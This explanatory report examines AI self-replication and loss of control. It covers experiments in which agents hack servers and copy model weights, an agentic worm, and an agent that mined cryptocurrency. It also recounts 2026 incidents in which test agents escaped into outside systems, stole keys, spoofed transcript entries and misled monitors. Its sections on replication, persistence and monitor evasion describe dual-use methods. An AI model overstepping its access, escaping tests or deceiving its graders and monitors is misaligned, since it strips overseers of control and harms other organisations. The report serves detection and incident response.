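In this test, only the Qwen models copied themselves. Claude and GPT models can't reach their own weights, so they installed those of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

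| Model running the attack | Weights it installed | Working copies |
|---|---|---:|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) |
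| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) |

These figures exclude runs in which the model refused. If refusals count as failures, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 40 runs and GPT-5.4 in 12 of 82.

The success rate rose from 6% to 81% in under a year, but better hacking explains little of the last and largest jump. Opus 4.5 gained full control of the server in all 37 runs, yet only six of its copies answered a request. Opus 4.6 gained full control in 35 of 36 runs, and 29 of its copies answered a request. The main improvement was in getting a large model to run on an unfamiliar machine. This is ordinary engineering work, and developers have good commercial reasons to keep improving their models at it.

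The 81% also applies only to the first copy. If Opus 4.6 installs Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen has to make the next copy, and it succeeded far less often.

Air and colleagues tested such chains. In one series, they started each new attack from a machine that an earlier agent had set up. Again excluding refusals, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of attempts at the first copy, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. If each copy had only one attempt, about one chain in a thousand would complete all three steps, but a real intruder could keep trying.

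The researchers also ran a chain of copies across four countries. Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to the United States, Finland and India, exploiting a different flaw each time. This took 2 hours 41 minutes, about 54 minutes per copy, and nobody intervened after the first instruction. The researchers then ended the experiment, although the last copy could have continued. One successful chain shows that such spread is possible, but not how often it would work.

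The researchers had told the agents to replicate and specified which machine to attack. Each target had one simple flaw, no defences, and login details stored where an intruder could find them. Each also had GPUs powerful enough to run the model, which few servers on the public internet have. Air and colleagues think finding machines that are both suitable and vulnerable would probably be the main obstacle outside a laboratory.

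Palisade also published a simulator in which Opus produces 13,000 copies in 12 hours. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the researchers regard this as an upper limit, not a forecast. One copy needs fewer than 14 doublings to become 13,000, so the result depends heavily on the simulator's assumption that suitable targets never run out.

### Spreading through a network

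An agent that takes over several machines doesn't need a GPU in every one. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm built around an open-weight model that fits on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Infected machines without a GPU ran only the agent program and sent their requests to infected machines that had one. This is like calling a developer's model through an account, except that no developer could cut off access.

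A traditional worm carries a fixed method of attack, so fixing one flaw can stop it. This worm, designed by a team led from the University of Toronto, looked for whatever weakness each machine had, whether a publicly known flaw or a common mistake such as a reused password.

The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, in an isolated network of 33 simulated machines. On average, it took full control of 23.1 machines (70%) and copied itself to 20.4 (62%). It needed about five days to reach half the network, or roughly four doublings at 30 hours each. Older worms spread faster because they don't have to call a model hundreds of times for each target.

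Every machine in the test had at least one weakness that the worm could exploit, and the network had no active defences. All the machines could reach one another, whereas many companies divide their networks into sections. Guan and colleagues expect that even basic divisions would have slowed the worm substantially. The worm also started with access to GPUs outside the network, which stood in for those of earlier victims, and used them until it captured its own.

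People designed this worm to spread, so it isn't evidence that an AI system would choose to. It does show that a fairly small public model can support an attack that lasts for days if skilled people build the software around it. Guan and colleagues report that the agent sometimes rewrote its own code to get past security controls. They had placed the controls that confined the experiment outside the machines the agent could change.

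### Why size matters

A model's weights have to fit in the memory of the GPUs that run it. The memory they need is roughly the number of parameters times the bytes used to store each one. A model with 27 billion parameters at two bytes each needs about 54 GB, and one with a trillion parameters at one byte each needs about 1,000 GB. Both need some extra memory for the text they are processing.

| Model | Memory for weights | GPUs with 80 GB each | Time to copy at 1 gigabit per second | Approximate rent per month |
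|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 27 billion parameters, two bytes each | 54 GB | 1 | 7 minutes | $700–1,500 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, as Palisade ran it | 119 GB | 2 | 16 minutes | $3,700–5,800 |
| 1 trillion parameters, one byte each | 1,000 GB | At least 13 | 2 hours 13 minutes | $24,000–38,000 |

The rents for the two smaller models are based on hourly prices from Air and colleagues, and the rent for the largest on the assumption that each GPU costs the same to rent as for Qwen3.5-122B.

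The smallest model in the table could run on one machine in a university laboratory, and the bill for renting such a machine might look like an expense for a student's project. The largest needs many GPUs with fast connections between them. The owner of such a cluster probably paid a great deal for it, needs it for other work, and would notice a sudden rise in its use.

Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant, said in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that self-replication is "not currently feasible" for a model as powerful as Claude Mythos because of the resources it would need. This is a good argument against such a model spreading through ordinary office computers, but it is weaker inside an AI company or a large cloud provider, where suitable hardware is common and the weights may already be nearby.

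Experts also told Live Science that moving such large files around a monitored network would probably look suspicious. Air and colleagues point out that companies working with AI routinely move large models. In some of their runs, the agent downloaded the public weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine, so no unusually large file left that machine.

The hardware needed for a given level of ability is also falling. Qwen3.6-27B has less than a quarter of the parameters of Qwen3.5-122B but produced working copies more often. Engineers can store each parameter in half a byte, usually with some loss of quality. A 27-billion-parameter model would then need about 13.5 GB of memory, which a good gaming computer can provide.

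### Renting computers

An agent with money could rent a machine from a cloud provider instead of breaking into one. It would get reliable hardware and a fast connection, and no victim would be looking for an intruder. But it would have to pass several account checks and pay the bill every month.

Payment is the first obstacle. Most providers want a bank card or money in advance, and an AI system has no bank account unless somebody gives it access to one. Claude Mythos 5 failed to buy even a phone number during the test in which it published malicious code on PyPI.

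Providers may also ask for a phone number or proof of identity, and they often limit how many expensive GPUs a new customer can rent. Black and colleagues found that identity checks were one of the main things their models could not handle, though that was in early 2025. They also warned that a person's help could make up for what the models lacked.

Few public experiments test these checks realistically, partly because researchers don't want to deceive real companies. Fudan University's *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication* explains that the team used an imitation cloud login on its own network for ethical reasons. Kinniment and colleagues gave their agents an Amazon cloud account for the tasks that needed one. Showing that a model can operate a rented machine therefore doesn't necessarily show that it could open an account to rent one.

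Billing alarms warn an account's owner when spending passes a chosen amount, which helps when somebody else is using the account. One rented GPU would stand out immediately at a small business that normally spends $200 a month, but it would add at most 0.3% to the bill at a company that spends $500,000. If an AI system opened the account itself, it would be the one to receive the warning.

Cloud providers also have abuse teams, which investigate complaints and can suspend a customer. A rented machine that attacks other computers will probably attract complaints eventually. If a customer only runs a model and pays the bills, the abuse team has little reason to look, and providers generally avoid inspecting what customers run.

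As with code repositories, a company's own agent may already have the access it needs. The company is an established customer that has passed the provider's identity check and has a card on file. The agent could start an extra machine, or leave one running after its task ends. The company can reduce this risk by giving each agent a spending limit, requiring approval for expensive GPUs and making rented machines shut down on a set date. These shutdowns will sometimes interrupt legitimate work that takes longer than planned.

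### Using hardware the agent already has

In late 2025, a team linked to Alibaba reported in *Let It Flow* that an agent it was training to do programming and other tasks had mined cryptocurrency without being instructed to. Mining means using computers to perform calculations that a cryptocurrency network rewards with new coins.

Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall detected attempts to reach internal systems from the training servers, along with traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder. But the alerts kept returning at irregular intervals, and when the researchers checked their training records, they found that the alerts coincided with times when the agent was running code.

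The agent had taken two actions that were not part of its task. It diverted GPUs from its own training to cryptocurrency mining, and it opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, which could have allowed remote access despite the firewall's limits on incoming traffic.

Earning money is the first of the four abilities in the ARC Evals definition, but the evidence doesn't show that this incident was the beginning of replication. The agent used hardware its developers had already given it, and *Let It Flow* doesn't describe it buying computing power or copying itself. The researchers regard the behaviour as a side effect of training. Still, the agent used valuable hardware for a purpose nobody had approved, and a firewall detected this before the people running the training did.

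An agent can also take too much of a resource it has permission to use. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models the job of keeping an online service running on a cluster. When demand rose, an agent could start more copies of the service, each including the model itself. More than half of the models showed a pronounced tendency to start too many.

Models that were equally able to copy themselves differed in restraint. In the version of the test with changing demand, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen-2.5-72B both copied themselves successfully in all ten trials. Claude never made more copies than the task required, while Qwen made too many every time. The agents had permission to use the cluster and didn't have to break into anything, so the study measures wasteful copying more than escape. But such copying could still leave an organisation with running copies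 that nobody remembers starting.

### Keeping a machine

An agent can lose a machine for reasons unrelated to security. The owner may restart the machine, wipe it for another project or stop paying for it. A copy of the agent that can't survive a restart may last only until the next routine update restarts the machine.

The 2026 experiments provide little evidence about whether an AI could keep computers it had obtained. Luo and colleagues ended each attempt as soon as the agent gained access, and Air and colleagues ended their chain after the third copy. The Toronto worm ran for a week, but nobody tried to remove it, and its designers deliberately left out features that would have made removal harder. RepliBench tested whether agents could set up lasting copies, and the models performed poorly.

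However, an AI system with many copies might not need to keep any particular machine. Its survival would then depend on how many new copies each one makes before somebody shuts it down. Suppose there are 100 copies. If each makes an average of 0.8 new copies before it is shut down, the next generation has 80, the one after that has 64, and eventually none remain. If the average is 1.2, the next two generations have 120 and 144. Defenders can therefore stop the spread without preventing every break-in, if they find copies quickly enough or leave few machines vulnerable.

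The AI Security Institute thinks the consequences of replication could range from something like "a particularly malignant spam bot" to costly cyberattacks, and warns that they may be especially difficult to reverse. A single copy on a rented GPU is easy to switch off once somebody finds it, but removing copies from many owners' machines in several countries is much harder, even if each copy is small.

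## Why does such activity go unnoticed, and for how long?

In the incidents of 2026, people took between one day and about seven months to notice that AI agents were acting outside the limits of their tests. The agents usually left plenty of evidence, but often nobody was monitoring the system they were using, or somebody saw a warning and decided it was harmless.

### What defenders can see

Login records show which credential opened an account, and when, but not who or what was using it.

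Network monitoring shows which machines exchanged data and how much, but rarely why. OpenAI's package store was supposed to download software from the internet, so some traffic between it and the internet was normal.

Defenders can also look for changes, such as a new administrator account or an altered program, but they need an accurate list of authorised accounts to spot an unauthorised one. Some equipment records very little. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found that some intruders in 2025 stayed hidden for longer because they had established themselves on network-edge devices that lack the usual monitoring.

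Many AI agents also leave evidence that human intruders don't, because they write out their reasoning before they act and the developer can keep the text. This text can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out. But a model may not write down everything that influences it, and usually only the developer can read the text. Hugging Face could see what the agents did to its servers but couldn't read their reasoning. OpenAI had the reasoning, but had focused its monitoring of such text on agents that write code for its staff.

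### How long detection took

| What happened | Began | Noticed | Delay | What drew attention |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Agents took over OpenAI's package store | June 26 | June 27 | 1 day | A security alert, after which staff advised that the run need not stop |
| The same takeover | June 26 | July 5 | 9 days | An outage caused by the agents' traffic |
| Agents entered Hugging Face, as seen by Hugging Face | July 11 | By July 13 | About 2 days | Several security signals, taken together |
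| Agents entered Hugging Face, as seen by OpenAI | July 11 | July 20 | 9 days | A July 19 alert about a different break-in |
| Agents in AISI's test targeted real people | July 25 | July 28 | 3 days | Unusual data transfers |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | January | August | About 7 months | Staff gathering transcripts for METR |

OpenAI was partly lucky on July 19. The alert concerned agents breaking further into OpenAI's own systems, activity that OpenAI describes as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. Responders found the Hugging Face credentials while investigating the alert. Two days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after July 13, the company might have taken much longer to learn that the agents were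 responsible for the intrusion.

At AISI, almost all of the delay came before the alert. Staff began reviewing the agents' work within minutes of it and soon stopped every run.

Anthropic's delay came from searching an incomplete set of transcripts. In July, after OpenAI's disclosure, it searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, staff discovered that other tests had also had an internet connection. The July search had missed the transcripts from those tests, which included the January incident.

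Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software first filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) that had them. A person reading one transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read that many. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring about attacks over the internet, but the first step could have missed an agent that misused only internal systems.

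### Comparison with ordinary intrusions

Dwell time is the time between an intrusion and its discovery. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median dwell time in cases Mandiant investigated in 2025 was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases in which North Korean IT workers had obtained jobs at the victim company.

Most of the delays in the table are shorter than 14 days, but these agents made little effort to stay hidden from people. They sent so much traffic that they brought down the package store. The table also omits incidents that nobody has found yet. An AI system that tried to keep its access quietly might go unnoticed for closer to as long as the espionage cases did.

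Agents can also do more in the time they have. OpenAI's agents went from one Hugging Face worker to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours, and 14 days is more than 25 times as long.

An intrusion can also go unnoticed for longer than the evidence is kept. Kutscher describes a backdoor that went undiscovered for nearly 400 days, while a standard policy is to keep logs for 90. Under that policy, roughly the first 310 days of records would be gone by the time somebody found the backdoor, including any sign of how the intruder got in. Anthropic could investigate its January incident in August because it still had the transcripts. Keeping records longer costs money, but without them an organisation may never learn which other systems it needs to check.

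### Research systems with little monitoring

All three organisations monitored their tests less closely than the models' abilities called for. AISI caught its agents through general network security because it had no monitor built to watch the test as it ran. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that a company-wide security effort that spring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live, but mostly had software review a sample of transcripts afterwards.

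With their hacking filters off as well, the models had the fewest restrictions in places where people were least likely to notice a problem.

Monitoring a hacking test is difficult because the assigned work looks like an attack. When Anthropic ran its product filters over the transcripts of its first three incidents, the filters flagged more than 40% of the steps in each, including many from before the model reached the internet. Filters like these would also stop almost every legitimate hacking test. A useful monitor needs information about which targets belong to the test, so Anthropic now asks outside testers to give their monitors that information. It has also built a live monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

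OpenAI is extending a common monitoring standard across its research systems, and AISI is introducing monitors that can flag or block actions during a test.

### Warnings that people misjudged

On June 27, a security tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. Responders traced the scanning to the hacking test and found that agents were using the package store to exchange messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents had taken over the store the day before, and they kept their access for another eight days.

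The advice was a serious but understandable mistake, since an agent in a hacking test is supposed to look for weaknesses. False alarms make such mistakes more likely. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent tasks a day, one of them involves a real intrusion, and its monitor wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Staff will receive about 100 false alarms for each real one, so someone who dismisses every alert will be right 99% of the time.

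Anthropic had a similar problem with flawed training tasks rather than intrusions. Its automated monitors flagged tasks that a model could pass by cheating, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in use longer. By spring 2026, staff were creating new tasks faster than the company could check them.

Kutscher recommends treating even routine malware alerts as urgent. In 2022, criminals who first broke into a network typically took more than eight hours to hand their access to another group, but by 2025 the median was 22 seconds. The advice makes sense only if an organisation has enough people to follow it or can reduce the number of false alarms.

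OpenAI has instead changed what happens when staff are unsure. Its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. If responders can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. On July 19, the alert came at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents stole credentials that let them read 956 of the company's stored secrets, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. A pause within an hour of the alert would have prevented the theft. Under the new rule, staff will sometimes interrupt expensive experiments over false alarms.

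### Facts split between teams

The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board, although the June responders had seen it and another team had noticed agents using one in May. If the leaders had known this, they might have treated the outage as part of a pattern of behaviour and not just as a compromised server.

OpenAI attributes some of the difficulty to the fact that different behaviours can look like different teams' responsibility. An agent that leaves notes for other agents may look like a matter for alignment researchers, while a network scan looks like one for the security team. The company is writing rules on which behaviour staff must report, who must join the response and who can stop a run.

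Hugging Face had trouble combining its evidence too. Several of its security tools raised alerts during the attack, but according to noze's summary of the company's timeline, the alerts had too low a priority and nobody connected them while the attack was spreading. Hugging Face says a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts eventually connected them. Most of the attack took place over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

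### Can investigators trust the records?

An AI agent's transcript should show each action the agent took and the result. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. In one, an agent appeared to run a harmless command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST" because the agent had arranged for something else to run.

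All the false entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The agents' reasoning showed that they were trying to deceive the software they thought would mark their work, rather than people. But the 7% is a minimum, because the investigators' automated search missed some cases they already knew about, and more skilful falsifications would be harder to find.

However, OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the false results in METR's transcripts. The transcripts may have accurately recorded false output from the agent's tools. In that case nobody altered the log, but a person reading it would still be misled.

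The timing of a copy also matters, because agents may change records before they are copied. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, a day after agents gained control of the machines that stored it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed the messages but could not rule it out. On July 19, agents also obtained credentials for the security tool that raised the alert that day. Organisations can reduce this risk by continuously sending logs to separate storage that the agents and their machines can't change.

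### When written reasoning misleads a monitor

Anthropic tested whether its existing monitors would have caught its first three incidents. In one, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. In the third, an internal research model broke into unrelated systems and stopped when it realised they were real.

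The table compares two of the monitors. Auto mode, a feature of Claude Code, checks actions before they happen, and the offline monitor reviews transcripts afterwards.

| Model in the incident | Actions auto mode would have blocked | Result from the offline monitor |
|---|---:|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions, so it would probably have missed the incident |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
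| Internal research model | 7% | Caught the incident, probably only because the model described the harm |

Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the offline monitor, also a Claude model, treated this as true. The monitor flagged about 50% of the actions when Anthropic removed Mythos 5's written reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results.

Removing the reasoning every time would not solve the problem. With the research model, the monitor flagged only the model's own statements about what it had done, and none of the actions or results. It might be better to run two reviews, one with the reasoning and one without, and have someone investigate if either raises a concern. This would roughly double the cost and produce more false alarms.

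The same reasoning also misled people. In July, Anthropic said its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they thought the targets were simulated. It later decided that it should not have based such a strong claim on the models' own statements. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results from the incident one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly said so about only 1% during the incident.

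A model may also write different things depending on who it expects to read them. In replays of the incident, researchers asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might cause real harm. It acknowledged this 13% of the time, and 27% of the time when they described its answer as a private note. Training could make this worse, because a model might learn to hide its real reasoning if its written reasoning is used as training material. Anthropic tries to avoid this, but found in spring 2026 that some training runs had accidentally used models' written reasoning.

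METR had a similar problem. It found that the AI agents analysing its transcripts often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. One described the harmful draft change at Hugging Face without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. Another suggested that the change was less worrying because other agents on the message board had approved it.

Anthropic reports that its new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. It built them after the first three incidents came to light, so their success on those cases doesn't show how well they would detect unfamiliar behaviour.

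### Would OpenAI's current monitoring have prevented the attack?

OpenAI says that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents reached the internet on July 8, three days before the breach, and often wrote openly about what they were doing. OpenAI also found that the automatic reviewer in its coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it tested.

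But this judgement was made in hindsight, when OpenAI already knew which runs to examine and what the agents had done. It is also unclear how many harmless runs the monitor would have flagged in the same week. An alert would have helped only if somebody acted on it, and in June staff received a correct warning but let the test continue. The new rule about pausing uncertain cases may therefore matter as much as the new monitor.

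### Warnings from outside

People outside an AI company can't read its internal logs, but they may notice the effects of an agent's actions. In 2025, organisations were the first to detect the intrusion in 52% of the cases Mandiant investigated, up from 43% in 2024. In the rest, they first heard about it from someone else.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. It combines seven indicators, including deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources, into a scale from 0 to 5. At level 1, these behaviours appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in ordinary use, and at level 3 the incidents form a consistent pattern. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, several indicators in one case, concealment or measurable harm. At level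 5, attempts to correct the AI system no longer work.

The scale could help officials agree in advance on when to act, but the Hugging Face attack is hard to place on it. The attack began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but in July 2026 it reached another company's live service and combined deception with stolen access, which is closer to level 4. The levels work best when tests stay separate from the outside world.

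*Signals in the Noise*, a study that included interviews with 14 experts, looks for evidence that anyone could collect. It identifies 12 observable traces and recommends three priorities: collecting conversations in which users report worrying behaviour by AI systems, searching public records of internet infrastructure for unexpected connections or copies, and comparing what an AI system says it is doing with what it actually does.

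The second priority is the most relevant to footholds, but the paper rates its feasibility as low unless regulators can obtain private data. It rates monitoring traffic to the few large companies that run advanced models for customers as more promising, because an agent that depends on such a model must keep contacting one of them. However, those companies hold most of the useful records, and an agent running a small model on a captured machine would not need to contact them. The paper acknowledges that public information can't be used to detect loss of control in real time and should supplement other monitoring.

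So far, public disclosures by the companies involved have probably helped detection more than any formal set of indicators. Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16, so when OpenAI found the stolen credentials four days later, it could connect them to that break-in. OpenAI's disclosure then prompted Anthropic to search its transcripts, and Anthropic found the January incident while preparing to share some of them with METR.

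## Can an AI be removed once it has footholds?

Stopping a misbehaving AI agent can take minutes once somebody notices it. Removing its footholds takes much longer, because the accounts it created, the keys it copied and the software it altered keep working after it stops. Security engineers use the term "eviction" for removing every foothold so that an intruder can't return. When a person breaks into a network, the main worry is that the same person will come back. But a different AI agent, even one running on a different model, can find what an earlier one left and continue from there, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026.

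### The return on July 19

On July 13, agents stole the key that OpenAI's package store used to sign administrator tokens. A copy of the key stayed in a part of the store that other agents could read without logging in. The copy was encrypted, but the means to decrypt it and code for making tokens were in the same place.

Six days later, agents in a separate test run found this material. They ran on another internal model, from the same family as Astra, which was then OpenAI's next planned release. They decrypted the key and made a new administrator token, which the store accepted. OpenAI explains that these agents didn't need to keep a program hidden in the store because they could make new credentials at any time.

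A search for malicious software could therefore have missed the most important foothold, a stored file. Switching off the model behind the July 13 theft wouldn't have helped either, because a different model used the key. Before responders stopped the tests, agents had gained administrator access to a cluster and opened public entry points that may have exposed part of OpenAI's test infrastructure to the internet.

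### OpenAI's clean-up

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July 19 | Began stopping the hacking tests |
| July 20 | Removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages, and blocked new runs of the test |
| By July 23 | Reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, and locked down the weights |
| July 25 | Stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it |
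| July 29 | Found and shut down one more version from the same family |

The 311 repositories were storage areas inside the package store, not collections of source code. Responders also wiped and reinstalled the machines they knew agents had compromised, and started rebuilding the affected cluster, its database and its storage. OpenAI's late-August report gives no completion date for the rebuild. The company eventually removed the package store from this research environment, so the stolen key no longer gave access to anything there.

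The July 29 discovery is the most worrying entry in the table. During training, a developer saves many versions of a model, called checkpoints, and each can run separately. OpenAI found another checkpoint in use six days after reporting that everything was shut down, even though it owned the weights, had help from outside experts and was looking for this family of models. The checkpoint had little traffic, which probably made it easier to overlook. OpenAI doesn't connect this checkpoint to any further break-in.

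The agents had sent a signing key to an external site and left files in someone's account at Organization 1, the outside storage service. OpenAI arranged to preserve those files as evidence and then remove them from public view. It couldn't tell from its own systems alone whether anyone else had already copied them.

This account of the clean-up comes from OpenAI. The study by Wijk and colleagues stopped at July 13, so no independent investigator has published a check on whether the eviction was complete.

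### The odds of finding everything

Suppose an intruder has left 22 footholds, the same as the number of accounts OpenAI removed on July 20. Responders have a 95% chance of finding each one, and finding one makes no difference to their chance of finding another. The probability that they find all 22 is

0.95^22 ≈ 0.32

Suppose an AI has 22 footholds and defenders have a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. They have about a one in three chance of finding all 22, and on average they miss 1.1. If they improve to 99% for each foothold, the chance of finding them all rises to about 80%. To be 95% sure of finding them all, they would need a success rate of about 99.8% for each.

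One missed foothold may be enough to undo the work. An intruder with a single administrator account can create another 22.

Real searches aren't independent, though. Administrator accounts normally appear in one list, and an engineer who checks it against the approved accounts may spot all 22 at once. In the extreme case, where responders find either every foothold or none, the chance of finding them all rises from 32% to 95%. But the failures are then much worse, because responders can overlook a whole category. They might remove every rogue account and never think to look for a copied key, which doesn't appear in any list of users.

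The example also uses a fixed number of footholds. An intruder who still has access can add more during the search, and may hide some better than others. Responders also don't know the true total. OpenAI's figure of 22 includes only the footholds the company removed, not any it missed.

### Why rebuilding is safer

When responders rebuild a system, they reinstall it from a copy they trust and restore only data they have checked. This removes hidden accounts on the old system, including any that nobody found, which is the main advantage of rebuilding over removing footholds one at a time.

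Replacing every key has the same advantage, because defenders don't need to know which keys an intruder copied. Copying a key leaves no mark on it, so the safe assumption is that the intruder has copied every key within reach. Replacing the keys was a large job at OpenAI, since agents had read 956 stored secrets on July 19 alone.

The trusted copy has to be older than the intrusion, but it can be hard to tell when an intrusion began. Agents first wrote a file to the package store on April 20, according to OpenAI, but they didn't create administrator accounts until June 26. Restoring a backup from mid-June would have brought back the agents' message board, though not the rogue administrators. Restoring one from March would have avoided both, but it would have erased months of legitimate changes.

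Rebuilding also restores any flaws in the original software. OpenAI's first rebuild of the package store, in early July, failed within two days because agents found other flaws in it. Replacing the signing key on July 14 would have made the stolen copy useless, but agents could have stolen the new key the same way unless OpenAI also fixed the flaw that allowed the theft.

### The order of a response

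NIST's 2012 guide divides incident response into four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review of what happened. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* bases its own steps on this sequence. In 2025 NIST replaced the guide with *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management*, which treats incident response as part of an organisation's everyday risk management. The change makes sense for AI agents because much of the work, such as keeping clean backups and a list of every key, has to happen before anything goes wrong.

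The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave more specific instructions after the SolarWinds attack. The Russian intruders had moved from SolarWinds' software into the systems that let staff log in to Microsoft's cloud, so removing the altered update wouldn't necessarily remove them. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* sets out three phases: identify the intruder's activity and prepare the network, remove the intruder and rebuild systems, and check that the eviction worked.

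Applied to an AI agent, a sound response would go roughly as follows:

1. Preserve evidence by copying logs, transcripts and affected machines to storage that no agent can reach. Deleting a rogue account first may destroy the best record of what it did.
2. Cut access by stopping the agents, disconnecting the affected systems and cancelling the credentials that responders already know about.
3. Replace every key the intruder could have read, from a machine the intruder never controlled.
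4. Rebuild affected systems from a trusted copy, with the known flaws fixed.
5. Verify the result by watching for old credentials, unexpected accounts and connections to places the agents used before.
6. Warn third parties whose credentials or systems the agents reached.

This order is flexible. Responders should warn third parties as soon as they know whom to warn, because another company can't cancel a stolen credential until it knows about the theft. Some organisations also have legal duties to report. Responders will need to replace some keys again if they discover that the agents still had access during the first replacement.

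Preserving evidence can also conflict with cutting access. Responders may watch a human spy for days so that they can close every way in at once and avoid alerting the spy too early. Waiting is much riskier with AI agents, which can spread through a network within hours. An organisation that already sends its logs and transcripts to separate storage can disconnect an agent immediately without losing much evidence.

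*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) describes how the safety filters on commercial AI models blocked Hugging Face's responders when they submitted attack commands and malicious code for analysis. The filters couldn't distinguish people investigating an attack from people planning one. Responders need to arrange access to a suitable model in advance, preferably one with no connection to the agents they are investigating.

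Fully removing an intruder is disruptive. CISA's *SolarWinds and AD M365 Compromise Risk Decisions for Leaders* warned senior officials that evicting the intruder would be complex and would mean disconnecting their networks from the internet for several days. SecurityWeek put the disconnection at three to five days. A government department might manage that, but a hospital or payment company would find it very hard, and its managers might reasonably choose to remove footholds one by one and accept the risk of missing some.

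Defenders keep checking long after the network is back online. According to Alder, who edits The HIPAA Journal, the last phase of the guidance includes steps over the 60 days after eviction, because the Russian group had shown "extreme patience with follow-on activity". AI agents may not be patient in that sense, but a key saved in a shared folder can stay there indefinitely until an agent that can use it finds it.

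### Can a developer always switch it off?

Some people think this worry is exaggerated because the most capable models run on their developers' own servers. If a developer stops serving a model, every agent built on it stops, wherever the agent's other software is running. The incidents of 2026 give this view considerable support. AISI stopped all its test runs within an hour of an alert, and OpenAI could shut down its research model without anyone else's permission.

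But the developer first has to know what to switch off. OpenAI took nine days to connect its tests to the Hugging Face break-in, and in August it was still developing a tool to find and halt a given kind of test across the company. An agent using an ordinary customer's account would be harder to find, because its requests would be mixed in with those of millions of legitimate users. The developer could stop it by withdrawing the entire model, but that would also interrupt every other user's work. Developers will be more reluctant to do this as more hospitals, banks and governments depend on their models.

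Nor does switching off a model cancel the keys it has stolen, as the return on July 19 showed.

If the weights are running on machines the developer doesn't control, the developer cannot shut the model down. In the 2026 experiments, the open-weight models that agents installed on captured machines were much less capable than the best hosted models. A stolen copy of a leading model would be far more serious, but few sites have the hardware to run one, so defenders would have a limited number of places to search.

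So the argument holds for a hosted model whose developer knows about the problem and is willing to act, but it gives little reassurance about a model that can run on a single graphics processor owned by someone else.

### Machines that belong to other people

Police and technology companies have long experience removing unwanted software from computers they don't own. Much of that experience comes from botnets, large groups of infected computers that take instructions from a central operator.

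In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took over the servers that controlled Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to deliver other malicious software. In April, they used those servers to remove Emotet from infected machines. But by November its operators had rebuilt it using machines that another botnet already controlled, and it was spreading again.

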